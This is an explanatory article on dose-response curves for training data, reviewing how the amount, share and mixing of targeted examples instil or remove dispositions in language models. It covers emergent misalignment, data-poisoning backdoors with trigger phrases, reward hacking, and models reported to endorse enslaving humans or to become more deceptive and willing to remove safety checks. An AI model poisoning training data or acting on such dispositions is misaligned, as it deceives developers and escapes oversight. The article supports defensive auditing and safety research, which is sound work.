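# Dose-response curves for training data: how much it takes to instil or remove a disposition in a language model

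## The question and the background it needs

A dose-response curve for training data relates the amount of one kind of example in a language model's training set to how often the trained model shows a given behaviour. Developers need such curves to decide, for instance, whether to clean a training set. For example, a company has 6,000 question-and-answer examples for adapting a chatbot to financial questions. A spot check suggests that about 2% of the answers, some 120, nudge the customer towards reckless bets and may teach the chatbot to do the same. Someone would have to read the whole set to find them all, so the company needs to know whether 2% is too little to matter.

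Published experiments differ on how much bad data it takes to cause wider bad behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with varying shares of subtly wrong health advice, and saw wider bad behaviour once that share reached 25%. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a misalignment score of 39 with only 10% harmful data, against 71 when all the data was harmful. The smallest harmful share tested in that experiment was 10%, so it did not cover the developer's 2%.

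The question is how much targeted data (examples that push a model towards some behaviour) it takes to instil the behaviour, and how much data must be filtered out before training, or added as corrective examples afterwards, to remove it. Filtering moves a model back along the same dose-response curve towards zero, while corrective training has its own curve, which can look very different. For example, Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code.

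The answers determine how strict a filter should be, how much corrective data to add and how much of a dataset to audit. Suppose bad examples do harm only when they make up more than 25% of a dataset. An auditor who recognises them on sight then needs a random sample of just 11 examples to have a 95% chance of catching at least one at that threshold. If 2% is enough to do harm, the sample has to be about 150, and if 0.1% is enough, about 3,000.

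### Dispositions, training stages and measurement

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. One bad answer is weak evidence of a disposition, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers therefore give a model many prompts and record the response rate, which is the percentage of answers that show the behaviour. They compare this with the background rate, which comes from a model trained in the same way on clean data alone. A model that has not been fine-tuned is a poor substitute, because training on clean data can also change behaviour. In one of Kaplan's exploratory comparisons, fine-tuning on correct medical advice cut a model's rate of refusing harmful requests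 by 31 percentage points.

Targeted data can enter at any stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised material mixed with general text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. Post-training, which turns the result into a usable assistant, used 45 billion across the family, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). So 2% of the training data can mean 118 billion tokens of pretraining text, 2 billion tokens of midtraining text or the developer's 120 examples.

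*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that discussion of misaligned AIs in pretraining text can make a model less aligned, even after post-training. It is less clear how much of this text it takes. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors listed the amount needed, and the best stage for adding it, among the things still to study.

Post-training usually includes two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers to prompts, so a researcher can count the bad answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards some of them, which makes the dose harder to define. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and the habit spread to answers without that personality.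 OpenAI removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words.

A random seed is a number that determines the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed, called replicates, shows how much of a result is due to chance. To score thousands of answers, researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a second language model that labels each answer according to written instructions.

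### Emergent misalignment

Many of the dose experiments study emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave harmful or illegal advice and asserted that AIs should enslave humans, in response to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

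The controls matter for any discussion of doses. Training on secure code had no such effect, and training on the same insecure code apparently had none either when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore concluded that the assistant's perceived intent counts as well as the content. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version did give misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, a pattern they call conditional misalignment.

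The original experiment compared training entirely on insecure code with no such training, so it gives only the two ends of a dose-response curve.

### Four shapes a curve can take

Suppose the developer with the 2% problem knows that a model trained only on the reckless answers misbehaves in 40% of its replies, and that a model trained on none of them never misbehaves. The misbehaviour rate at 2% still depends on the shape of the curve between those two points.

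If the dose-response curve is a straight line, 2% of the data produces 2% of the full effect, which is 0.8 percentage points, or one bad reply in 125. Any share of harmful data then does some harm, but a small share does little, and each example removed brings the same benefit. Kaplan's results for Qwen3.5-9B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, come fairly close to this. As the share of harmful medical advice in training rose from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%, the model's rate of aligned answers to questions about its own resources and influence fell by 5, 15, 30 and 43 percentage points. The 5-point fall at 25% is smaller than the 11 points or so that a straight line to 43 would give.

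An S-shaped curve starts nearly flat, climbs steeply and levels off. A standard formula for it is

extra response = M × dⁿ / (ED50ⁿ + dⁿ)

where d is the dose, M the maximum effect, ED50 the dose that produces half of that maximum, and n the steepness. Take M as 40 points and ED50 as a 30% share. With n = 3, a 2% dose adds about 0.01 points, one bad reply in 8,400, and the developer might reasonably leave the data alone while making sure that the share never creeps up towards the steep part. With n = 1 the flat start disappears, and the same 2% adds 2.5 points, one bad reply in 40. Both curves pass through 20 points at a 30% dose, so an experiment at that dose alone could not tell them apart, although their predictions for 2% differ by a factor of about 200.

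Both patterns occur in practice. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures of ordinary tweets and short, highly popular "junk" tweets. At junk shares of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%, the model's risk score for following harmful instructions was 68.0, 68.6, 89.0, 90.6 and 88.8, which looks S-shaped. Its accuracy on a science test fell more gradually over the same range, from 72.1 to 57.2, so the shape of the curve depends on the behaviour measured as well as on the data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a random 5% of a bad-advice dataset misaligned a model about as much as the whole set, while 1% had little effect. The researchers trained on the 5% alone and did not replace the rest with clean data, so the figure describes a number of examples more than a share of a mixture.

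With a sharp threshold, the true effect is exactly zero until the dose passes some level. If that level were 10%, the developer could keep all 120 examples without affecting this disposition, and would only have to make sure the dose stayed below 10%.

A curve can also rise and then fall. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, studied a harmless disposition, answering in German, in training sets of 30,000 examples. On prompts that shared a cue with the targeted data, the rate of German answers was 0% with no targeted data, 58.7% when targeted data made up 30% of the set, and 0% when it made up the whole set. This is the worst of the four shapes for a developer, because a test that trained a model on the bad data alone would show no problem, and a filter that removed most but not all of the bad examples could make the model worse.

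Averaging over questions can hide a curve that rises and then falls. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data. Under prompts resembling the code training, average misalignment across all questions rose steadily with the share of code, but on some individual questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. They trained six models with different seeds at three of the doses, and the gap between peak and trough was too large to attribute to noise.

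### Three meanings of "threshold"

A report that a disposition appears "above a threshold of 25%" can mean three things. There may be a sharp threshold, with no effect at all below 25%. The effect may follow a smooth curve that rises steeply around 25%. Or 25% may be the experiment's detection limit, the lowest dose at which the effect was distinguishable from the background rate.

Training data can have an effect even below the steep stretch of a curve. In the S-shaped example above, 2% of the data added only 0.01 percentage points, but a chatbot that gives a million replies a day would produce about 120 extra bad ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the bad replies do.

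The detection limit is a property of the experiment, not of the model's true dose-response curve. With reasoning off, Kaplan's 25% dose produced a measured fall of 4.7 points, but with 30 base questions the experiment could reliably detect (80% of the time) only falls of about 8 points or more. The result therefore doesn't establish that there is a threshold between 25% and 50%. Using four times as many questions would halve the detection limit and might well lower the apparent threshold, whereas a real sharp threshold would stay in the same place.

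Detecting very small effects takes many replies. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. The straight-line prediction for the developer's 2% is a rise of 0.8 points, which is not much larger than that 0.5-point gap.

Changing how a disposition is measured can shift an apparent threshold even further. Kaplan tested Qwen's answers about its own resources and influence with reasoning switched on, and detected no change at any harmful share of the training data up to 75%, then a fall of about 9 points at 90%. With reasoning off, the same model trained at 75% had already fallen by 30 points. Wang and colleagues found that a feature inside GPT-4o linked to toxic characters became more active when 5% of the data was bad, though their misalignment score was still 0% at that dose. I would treat any published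 threshold for training data as a detection limit until there is evidence that it is more than that.

### What toxicology offers

Toxicologists have long faced the same difficulty. They test a few doses on groups of animals whose responses are noisy, then have to advise on exposures far below any they tested. In *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017) state that no experiment can prove the absence of an effect. As the dose shrinks, the response eventually becomes indistinguishable from the background, and the shape of the curve below that point stays unknown. They therefore use "biological threshold" for a dose below which the response is too small to matter, provided the study had enough power to detect a response large enough to matter.

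The question then becomes how large an effect would matter, not just whether one exists, and Hardy and colleagues say assessors should ideally consider this beforehand. This is also why they prefer reporting the benchmark dose, the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a small change chosen in advance, to the older practice of reporting the highest tested dose with no observed harm. The older figure can easily look reassuring when the study is weak.

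Training experiments differ from animal studies in two ways that affect how far the methods carry over. The first is that a researcher can start every run from an identical copy of a model, set the dose exactly and repeat the run as often as the budget allows. Kaplan used the same 6,000 medical questions at every dose and changed only how many of the correct answers were replaced with harmful ones. Each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller doses. With reasoning on, the 100% dose produced a fall of 12.1 points the first time and 12.4 when repeated with a new seed. Animals differ from one another, and Hardy and colleagues note that even a single individual's threshold can vary over time.

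The other difference is that a share of a training set cannot exceed 100%. A curve may still be climbing when it reaches that limit, as Kaplan's was with reasoning off, and then researchers cannot tell from the data what the maximum effect is or what dose produces half of it. In a set of fixed size, each added targeted example also displaces a clean one, so two quantities change at once. Clarke and colleagues attribute the fall in their curve to this displacement, saying that without clean examples for contrast, the model no longer associates the behaviour with the cue.

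## What to count as the dose: share, number or contrast with clean data

The developer with 120 reckless answers among 6,000 examples, a share of 2%, could halve that share by rewriting 60 of the bad answers as good ones, adding 6,000 clean examples, or deleting 61 of the bad answers. The resulting training sets differ in almost everything except the share. The table assumes one pass through the data in batches of 60. In each training step, the model processes one batch of examples and then adjusts its weights.

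| Change | Targeted examples | Clean examples | Share | Training steps | Targeted examples per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 5,880 | 2% | 100 | 1.2 |
| Rewrite 60 (total fixed) | 60 | 5,940 | 1% | 100 | 0.6 |
| Add 6,000 clean (targeted data fixed) | 120 | 11,880 | 1% | 200 | 0.6 |
| Delete 61 (clean data fixed) | 59 | 5,880 | 1% | 99 | 0.6 |

### Three ways to vary a dose

Each change in the table corresponds to a way of running a dose experiment, and published results often mix them up.

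Fixing the total amount of data keeps training length the same, but adding targeted data then means removing clean data, and either change could explain a result. Kaplan's medical-advice experiment and the GPT-4o experiment of Wang and colleagues both used this design.

When a researcher adds clean examples to a fixed set of targeted data, the training run gets longer. If the researcher keeps the number of steps constant instead, the model sees each targeted example less often.

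If the amount of clean data is fixed, adding targeted examples raises both their number and their share, and makes training slightly longer. The experiment in which a random 5% of a bad-advice dataset had about as much effect as the whole set is an extreme case of this, because it used no clean data.

A fixed total also makes share and number proportional, so no curve from that design alone can show which of them matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, varied the share of corrupted text within a fixed token budget and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law,

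damage ≈ C × (share)ᵃ

but both C and the exponent a drifted as training went on, and also changed with model size. The outcome here is general quality, not a disposition. Still, the same share did different amounts of damage depending on how long the model had trained.

### When the number matters more than the share

Research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training examples, used to state the dose as a share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged this practice in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a cue phrase to nonsense output. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250.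 Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the results were similar even though the share differed by a factor of about 22.

Model size and dataset size grew together in the main comparison. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset any dilution by the extra clean text. The researchers therefore also trained the 600-million and 2-billion models on half and double the standard amount of data, and the behaviour appeared after about the same number of targeted documents. These runs covered only a fourfold range of clean data, much narrower than the range in the main comparison. The researchers also tested only three counts of targeted documents, so "about 250" means somewhere between 100 and 250 for this behaviour.

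Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a cue, on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 targeted examples in all three sets. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs in which a set 100 times larger needs only about five more targeted examples for the same success rate, though they warn that other formulas could fit as well.

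These are simple behaviours, with a fixed cue and an easily recognised output. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They found that 2,500 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens left only a weak effect, on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. A broad disposition, such as giving reckless advice on many subjects, differs even more from producing nonsense on cue. The figure of 250 is therefore no reason for the developer to think that 120 bad answers are too few to matter.

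The share may also matter more for other kinds of learning. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt transitions in how well models learn facts as the mixing ratio changes.

### What a count leaves out

Examples differ in how much of the target behaviour they contain. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared training sets that each had 10 targeted examples. When each example contained the target content five times instead of once, the average success rate across 12 models rose from 26.0% to 57.7%.

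The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights, matters at least as much. A dose that looks harmless at a low rate may not be harmless at a higher one. When Souly and colleagues trained on a set of 1,000 examples and cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of targeted examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes 36 pairs of models with the same targeted data and dose but different learning rates. Sixteen of the models with the higher rate showed the behaviour in at least 60% of tests, and none with the lower rate did.

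The spacing of targeted examples over the run has a smaller effect. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and packed targeted examples into batches at densities of 10%, 25% and 50%. Success depended mostly on the total number of targeted examples the model saw, but denser batches required more of them. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on targeted data, and the same number of examples fills fewer steps when batches are denser. In fine-tuning, clustering the targeted examples at the start also weakened the result, because later clean training could erase the behaviour.

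### When clean data strengthens the effect

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, adding clean data made little difference, but Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data created the effect. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but another copy of the model can pick up the habit by training on them, an effect called subliminal learning. The prompts for these lists all included the user name Michael. The clean examples were number lists that the same model produced without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

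A model trained on 5,000 targeted examples alone never answered in German. Researchers then added up to 100,000 clean examples to the same 5,000, which reduced the share of targeted data from 100% to 4.8%. The rate of German answers rose from 0% to 72% for prompts naming Michael and stayed at 0% for other names. The rise-and-fall curve in the previous section, which peaked at 58.7% with a 30% share, came from the same experiment with the total number of examples fixed. A second set of runs gave 36.7% at that share and peaked at a 35% share, so the rise and fall is better established than the height or position of the peak.

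Adding clean data also lengthens training, which could have caused the rise. To check, the researchers trained on the 5,000 targeted examples alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and still got 0%. Training on 100,000 targeted examples with no clean data gave at most 4% at any point. The researchers did not run the control for training length on the smaller mixtures, so longer training could still explain part of the curve between the two ends.

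For answering in German, the number of exposures to targeted examples seems to matter more than the number of distinct examples. Ten passes over 5,000 targeted and 100,000 clean examples produced German answers 72.0% and 76.7% of the time in two sets of runs. One pass over 50,000 targeted and 1,000,000 clean examples produced them 84.0% of the time. Both schedules trained the model on 50,000 targeted examples, counting repeats, in about 8,200 steps.

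The effect also occurs without hidden signals in number lists. In a second experiment, the targeted examples were 600 requests from Michael, answered with American bird names that have gone out of use. When Qwen3-8B was trained on these alone, it answered unrelated questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time if the prompt named Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples, which gave bird names still in use, raised the rate to 71.9%. In training sets of 5,000 examples, the rate was highest when 2% to 15% of the examples were targeted, and at most 4.9% when 60% or more were. The true rates are probably well below these, because the LLM judge was lenient. A person checked 220 of a second model's answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. However, the judge rarely found the persona when the prompt used other names.

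The reward-hacking experiment shows the pattern in a case closer to safety concerns. Reward hacking means satisfying the letter of a scoring rule while missing its purpose. Clarke and colleagues trained models on such answers under a system prompt that openly asked for them, a technique meant to keep the habit from spreading to other prompts. Every training set had 970 examples, and every run had the same number of steps. When all the examples were reward hacks, 6.7% of answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% were reward hacks, the figure was 15.7%. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed near the untrained level, which makes this a case of conditional misalignment. The researchers reported each run at the best of five checkpoints, which inflates the rates a little, but the effect was only about 1 point for models trained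 only on clean data, much less than the 9-point difference between the 20% and 100% shares.

The digit experiment is the cleanest test because neither extra exposure nor extra training steps can explain its result. A small image classifier was trained on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the wrong label 7. It then labelled 9.8% of patched images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. That share rose to 60.5% when 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4 were added to the training data. The number of steps was the same, so the classifier saw each mislabelled image about 8 times instead of 38.

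### Which clean data counts

Clean data strengthened the effect only when it resembled the targeted data. In the digit experiment, adding another 9,000 correct images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the error rate to 6.2%. In the German experiment, replacing half of the clean number lists with general instructions and answers lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers. Replacing all of them lowered it to 0%.

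Under the reward-hacking prompt, again at a 20% share, the misalignment rate was 15.7% when the clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks, 9.7% with a general instruction dataset and 6.0% with school mathematics problems. Describing a training set as "80% clean data" is therefore incomplete, because the kind of clean data also affects the result. The targeted examples also need a feature that the clean ones lack. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts in the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in every setting they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

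When data already does harm on its own, adding clean examples can reduce that harm, as most people expect. Clarke and colleagues tested this with risky financial advice, which is close to the developer's case. Training on 1,500 examples of this advice alone made 19% to 25% of answers misaligned. Adding 30,000 clean, general examples lowered the rate to 3.4% to 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. But when the financial examples carried a distinctive system prompt, 49% to 54% of answers to test questions with that prompt were still misaligned, despite the same 30,000 clean examples. These results come from two runs per setting, and the researchers found no case with this dataset in which clean data was needed to create the effect.

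The developer should therefore check whether the 120 bad answers have something in common that the good ones lack, such as a template from one supplier. If they do, the other 5,880 examples are closely matched clean data and could teach the chatbot to give reckless advice whenever that template appears.

### How few targeted examples are enough

Clarke and colleagues also held the clean data fixed at 100,000 number lists and varied how many targeted examples there were. The rate of German answers at the end of training, averaged over three runs, was 0% with 400 targeted examples, 18.0% with 500, 32.7% with 650, 70.0% with 1,500 and 72.0% with 5,000.

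These results suggest a threshold between 400 and 500, but only weakly. Each run contributed only 50 answers to prompts naming Michael, so three runs could easily produce no German even if the true rate were 1%. Results at 500 also varied widely. In another three runs with the same settings, the highest rates during training were 30%, 0% and 0%.

The minimum also depends on batch size. With 500 targeted and 100,000 clean examples, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced no German, even though smaller batches mean more steps. Batches of 256 produced peak rates of 24%, 2% and 24%. The behaviour first appeared at roughly one targeted example per batch. Adding clean data lowers the number of targeted examples per batch, so it can weaken the effect when targeted examples are scarce. In batches of 128, going from 25,000 to 200,000 clean examples cut the peak rates from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. But one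 per batch is not a general threshold, because 1,500 targeted examples still gave peak rates of at least 42% when each batch held an average of only 0.48 of them.

In a second open model, Gemma 3 4B, the share of targeted examples was not enough to predict the result. At a share of 2.5%, the peak rate of German answers was 0% in a set of 30,000 examples, 750 of them targeted, and 92% in a set of 100,000, with 2,500 targeted. The first figure is an average of three runs and the second comes from a single run, but the gap is too large to ignore.

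### A regression model of the contrast

To explain the pattern, Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression in which the behaviour can have two causes: the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the cue (the name Michael). The two always occur together in the targeted data, so the data alone cannot determine which one leads to German. The regression also penalises changes from the original model, and this favours the task. The researchers assume that a whole task is a much stronger feature than a name, so attributing the behaviour to the task takes a smaller change. An ordinary chat prompt that mentions Michael contains no number task, so the model answers in English.

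Let t be the part of the behaviour attributed to the task and g the part attributed to the cue, where 1 is the whole behaviour. The regression chooses t and g to minimise

n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q n_c)t² + c g²

The first term is the error on the n_p targeted examples. The second counts against the task as the cause. It contains the n_c clean examples, which show the task without the behaviour, weighted by their similarity q to the targeted ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c express the penalty as numbers of examples, with a much smaller than c. At the minimum,

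n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + q n_c)t = c g

and solving for g, which Clarke and colleagues call L, gives

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

With the illustrative constants a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 targeted examples, q = 1 and no clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03, and the task gets 96% of the credit. Adding 100,000 clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 0.76. This is close to the measured response rate of 72%, but the match means little because L measures how strongly the regression links the behaviour to the cue, not how often the model responds. With 5,000 clean examples L is 0.63, yet one of the runs with that mixture never exceeded 14%.

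Further clean data barely raises L after that, because L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here and depends only on the number of targeted examples. This may reconcile the two sets of experiments. Souly and colleagues always mixed their targeted documents with vast amounts of ordinary text, so their results could have depended only on the number of targeted documents. The formula has no sharp threshold either. With unlimited clean data, cutting the targeted examples from 500 to 400 lowers L only from 0.25 to 0.21.

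For a fixed total, the formula gives a curve that rises and then falls, as observed. It puts the peak at a 50% share when the clean data is perfectly matched, and at a lower share when the match is poorer. The bird-name peak, somewhere between 2% and 15%, would require a very poor match. That seems unlikely, because the clean examples used the same requests and took their answers from the same book.

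Several results lie outside the formula altogether:

- Without clean data, L stays near 0.03 however many targeted examples there are. Yet Gemma reached an average peak rate of 26% with 50,000 targeted examples alone, and 100% with 200,000.
- More data of both kinds should always raise L. When the number lists came from a misaligned model, however, 4,743 targeted and 95,257 clean examples produced a misalignment rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each produced 26%.
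- The formula has no batches, so it cannot explain why 500 targeted examples worked in large batches and failed in small ones.
- The method of updating the weights also matters. Gemma learned the German habit with AdamW, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight, and never with plain gradient descent.

Clarke and colleagues call the formula a simplified hypothesis. It helps explain why clean data can work in either direction, but it is not suitable for calculating a safe dose. Their language-model experiments cover only fine-tuning of two small models, so the size of the effect in pretraining or in much larger models is unknown.

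### What a study should report

Readers can interpret a share only if they also have the numbers behind it. For the largest German mixture, a full statement of the dose would include 5,000 distinct targeted examples and 100,000 clean ones, ten passes, batches of 128 with about six targeted examples each, and 8,210 steps. It would also include the learning rate and its schedule, and the order of the data if the researcher did not shuffle it. If examples vary in length or in how much of the behaviour they contain, the statement should also include a token count and a description of that content.

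Researchers should also report whether the clean data covers the same task as the targeted data, who or what wrote its answers, and which features appear only in the targeted examples. They can then test the model with and without those features in the prompt.

Two extra comparisons resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. The first repeats the same share at two dataset sizes, as the Gemma runs did, to separate the effect of share from that of number. The second applies when the experiment adds clean data. It trains on the targeted examples alone for as many steps as the mixture, to separate the effect of the clean data from that of longer training. The developer should test the 120 suspect answers mixed into the real training set, not on their own, with the intended batch size and learning rate.

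## Measuring the response: prompts, judges and repeated runs

The dose-response curve for chatbots trained on several data mixtures can change with the choice of test questions, the way answers are scored and the number of times the training is repeated. With the same models, one set of questions can produce a flat line near zero while another produces a steep rise.

### Two prompts, two curves

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat answers, with the share of code ranging from 0% to 100%. They asked every model the same eight questions, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 100 answers to each. They asked the questions once on their own and once with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's question) telling the model to write its answer inside a Python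 text string. This instruction resembled the format of the training code but did not ask for bad behaviour.

With the plain questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every share up to 90%. With the coding prompt, the rate was already 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 at a 20% share, and reached 25.0% and 43.3% at 90%.

A developer who saw only the first set of results, from plain questions, would put the threshold above 90%. In the second set, GPT-4o shows about nine-tenths of its 90%-share effect when code makes up 20% of the data, and the paper reports some misalignment at 5%. The plain-question curve may also rise sharply between 90% and 100%. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, 20% of its answers to such questions were misaligned. If the two experiments are comparable, nearly all of the rise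 happens in that range.

Other coding cues also raised the rate. Code templates raised it most, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a smaller effect. The same split appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

In those mixtures the good and bad data looked nothing alike. Dubiński and colleagues also built recipe mixtures in which every fish dish was poisonous and every other dish was safe. Poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the set. Each test question had a plain version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time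 to one planning a seafood dinner party. It gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions of those questions.

The paper reports inconsistent results for the plain questions in this experiment. Its main text gives a misalignment rate of zero at every share, but an appendix reports that GPT-4.1 already gave misaligned answers to several of them at 10%, and that the problem grew at higher shares. The separation between cued and plain questions is therefore clearer for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1.

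If the developer's 120 reckless answers share a supplier's template, the test prompts should include that template. Dubiński and colleagues point out that a tester who has not seen the bad data is unlikely to guess the right cue. Testing the chatbot therefore cannot fully replace reading some of the training set.

### Which questions drive the average

An average over eight questions can depend on very few of them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the insecure code, then tested it using prompts with a similar classroom framing. The average misalignment rate was 8.0%. Nearly all of it came from three questions, about gender roles (30.4%), a single wish (16.5%) and ruling the world (14.4%), so a test without those three would have found almost no misalignment.

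In the mixtures of code and chat, the question about a single wish also produced one of the curves that rise and then fall, while on some other questions misalignment appeared abruptly at a certain share. The rise and fall is based on repeated runs but still calls for some caution, because testing eight questions at many shares gives many chances to find an odd-looking curve.

Part of this unevenness exists before any fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a question, could predict how aligned its answer to that question would be after training on narrow data. A question set that is sensitive for one model may therefore be less so for another.

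A larger comparison shows how much the usual eight questions can miss. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. They tested all 104 results on the eight questions and on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Averaged over the models, insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. A set of bad mathematics answers also scored 0.00, while deception rose by 0.31. (These figures give the rise as a fraction of the room left above the original model's rate, which is the formula toxicologists call extra risk.)

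Scores on the eight questions tracked the overall size of the change, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 104 models. They summarise the change reasonably well when misalignment is common, but a score of zero is weak evidence that a dose had no effect.

### Internal changes at lower doses

Wang and colleagues found an apparent threshold of 25% for bad health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the training data to misalign GPT-4o. They used 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A looser definition might well have lowered both figures.

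On a wider set of 179 prompts, the tendency to write insecure code emerged at a lower share of insecure code in the training data than broader kinds of misbehaviour did. Each behaviour was counted as emerging when it rose above the level of a model trained on secure code. This matters to the developer, whose main worry is that the chatbot will repeat the reckless financial advice. An experiment that measures only broad misalignment could overestimate how much of that advice the training data must contain before the chatbot repeats it.

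Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features, each tending to respond to one kind of content. One of these features rose at a 5% share of bad data, before the misalignment score did. They called it the "toxic persona" feature because it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. It rose with both bad code and bad health advice.

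An informal online replication found a similar gap in two small Llama models trained on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. It measured how far each model's activations had moved from those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, they had moved 28% as far as with 100%, and with 10%, 45% as far. LLM judges' scores showed no clear change in the answers below 100% bad advice with the first set of questions, or below 50% with questions optimised to reveal a change.

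An internal shift at 5% can be read in two ways. The first is that the feature helps cause bad answers and has already made them slightly more likely. Wang and colleagues have evidence that the feature helps cause bad answers. When they artificially raised it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they lowered it in misaligned models, misalignment fell. The feature also rose in a GPT-4o model that was trained on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests and scored 0% on the main evaluation. Other tests found that this model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. Dubiński's group found misalignment at a 5% share of insecure code when they used the coding prompt, which also fits this reading.

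On the second reading, the shift means only that the model has learned what the bad examples are like, without becoming more inclined to behave that way elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that raising the feature made the wrong answers in their training sets easier for GPT-4o to predict, so training could raise it simply because it helps the model imitate those answers. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data also scored as misaligned without a raised feature, although many of their answers were close to incoherent.

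The second reading is more plausible for the Llama models. A distance between activations reflects every difference between learning good and bad advice, such as wording and medical content. Two models trained on the same good advice with different seeds would also end up some distance apart, and a researcher has to subtract that distance before interpreting the 28%.

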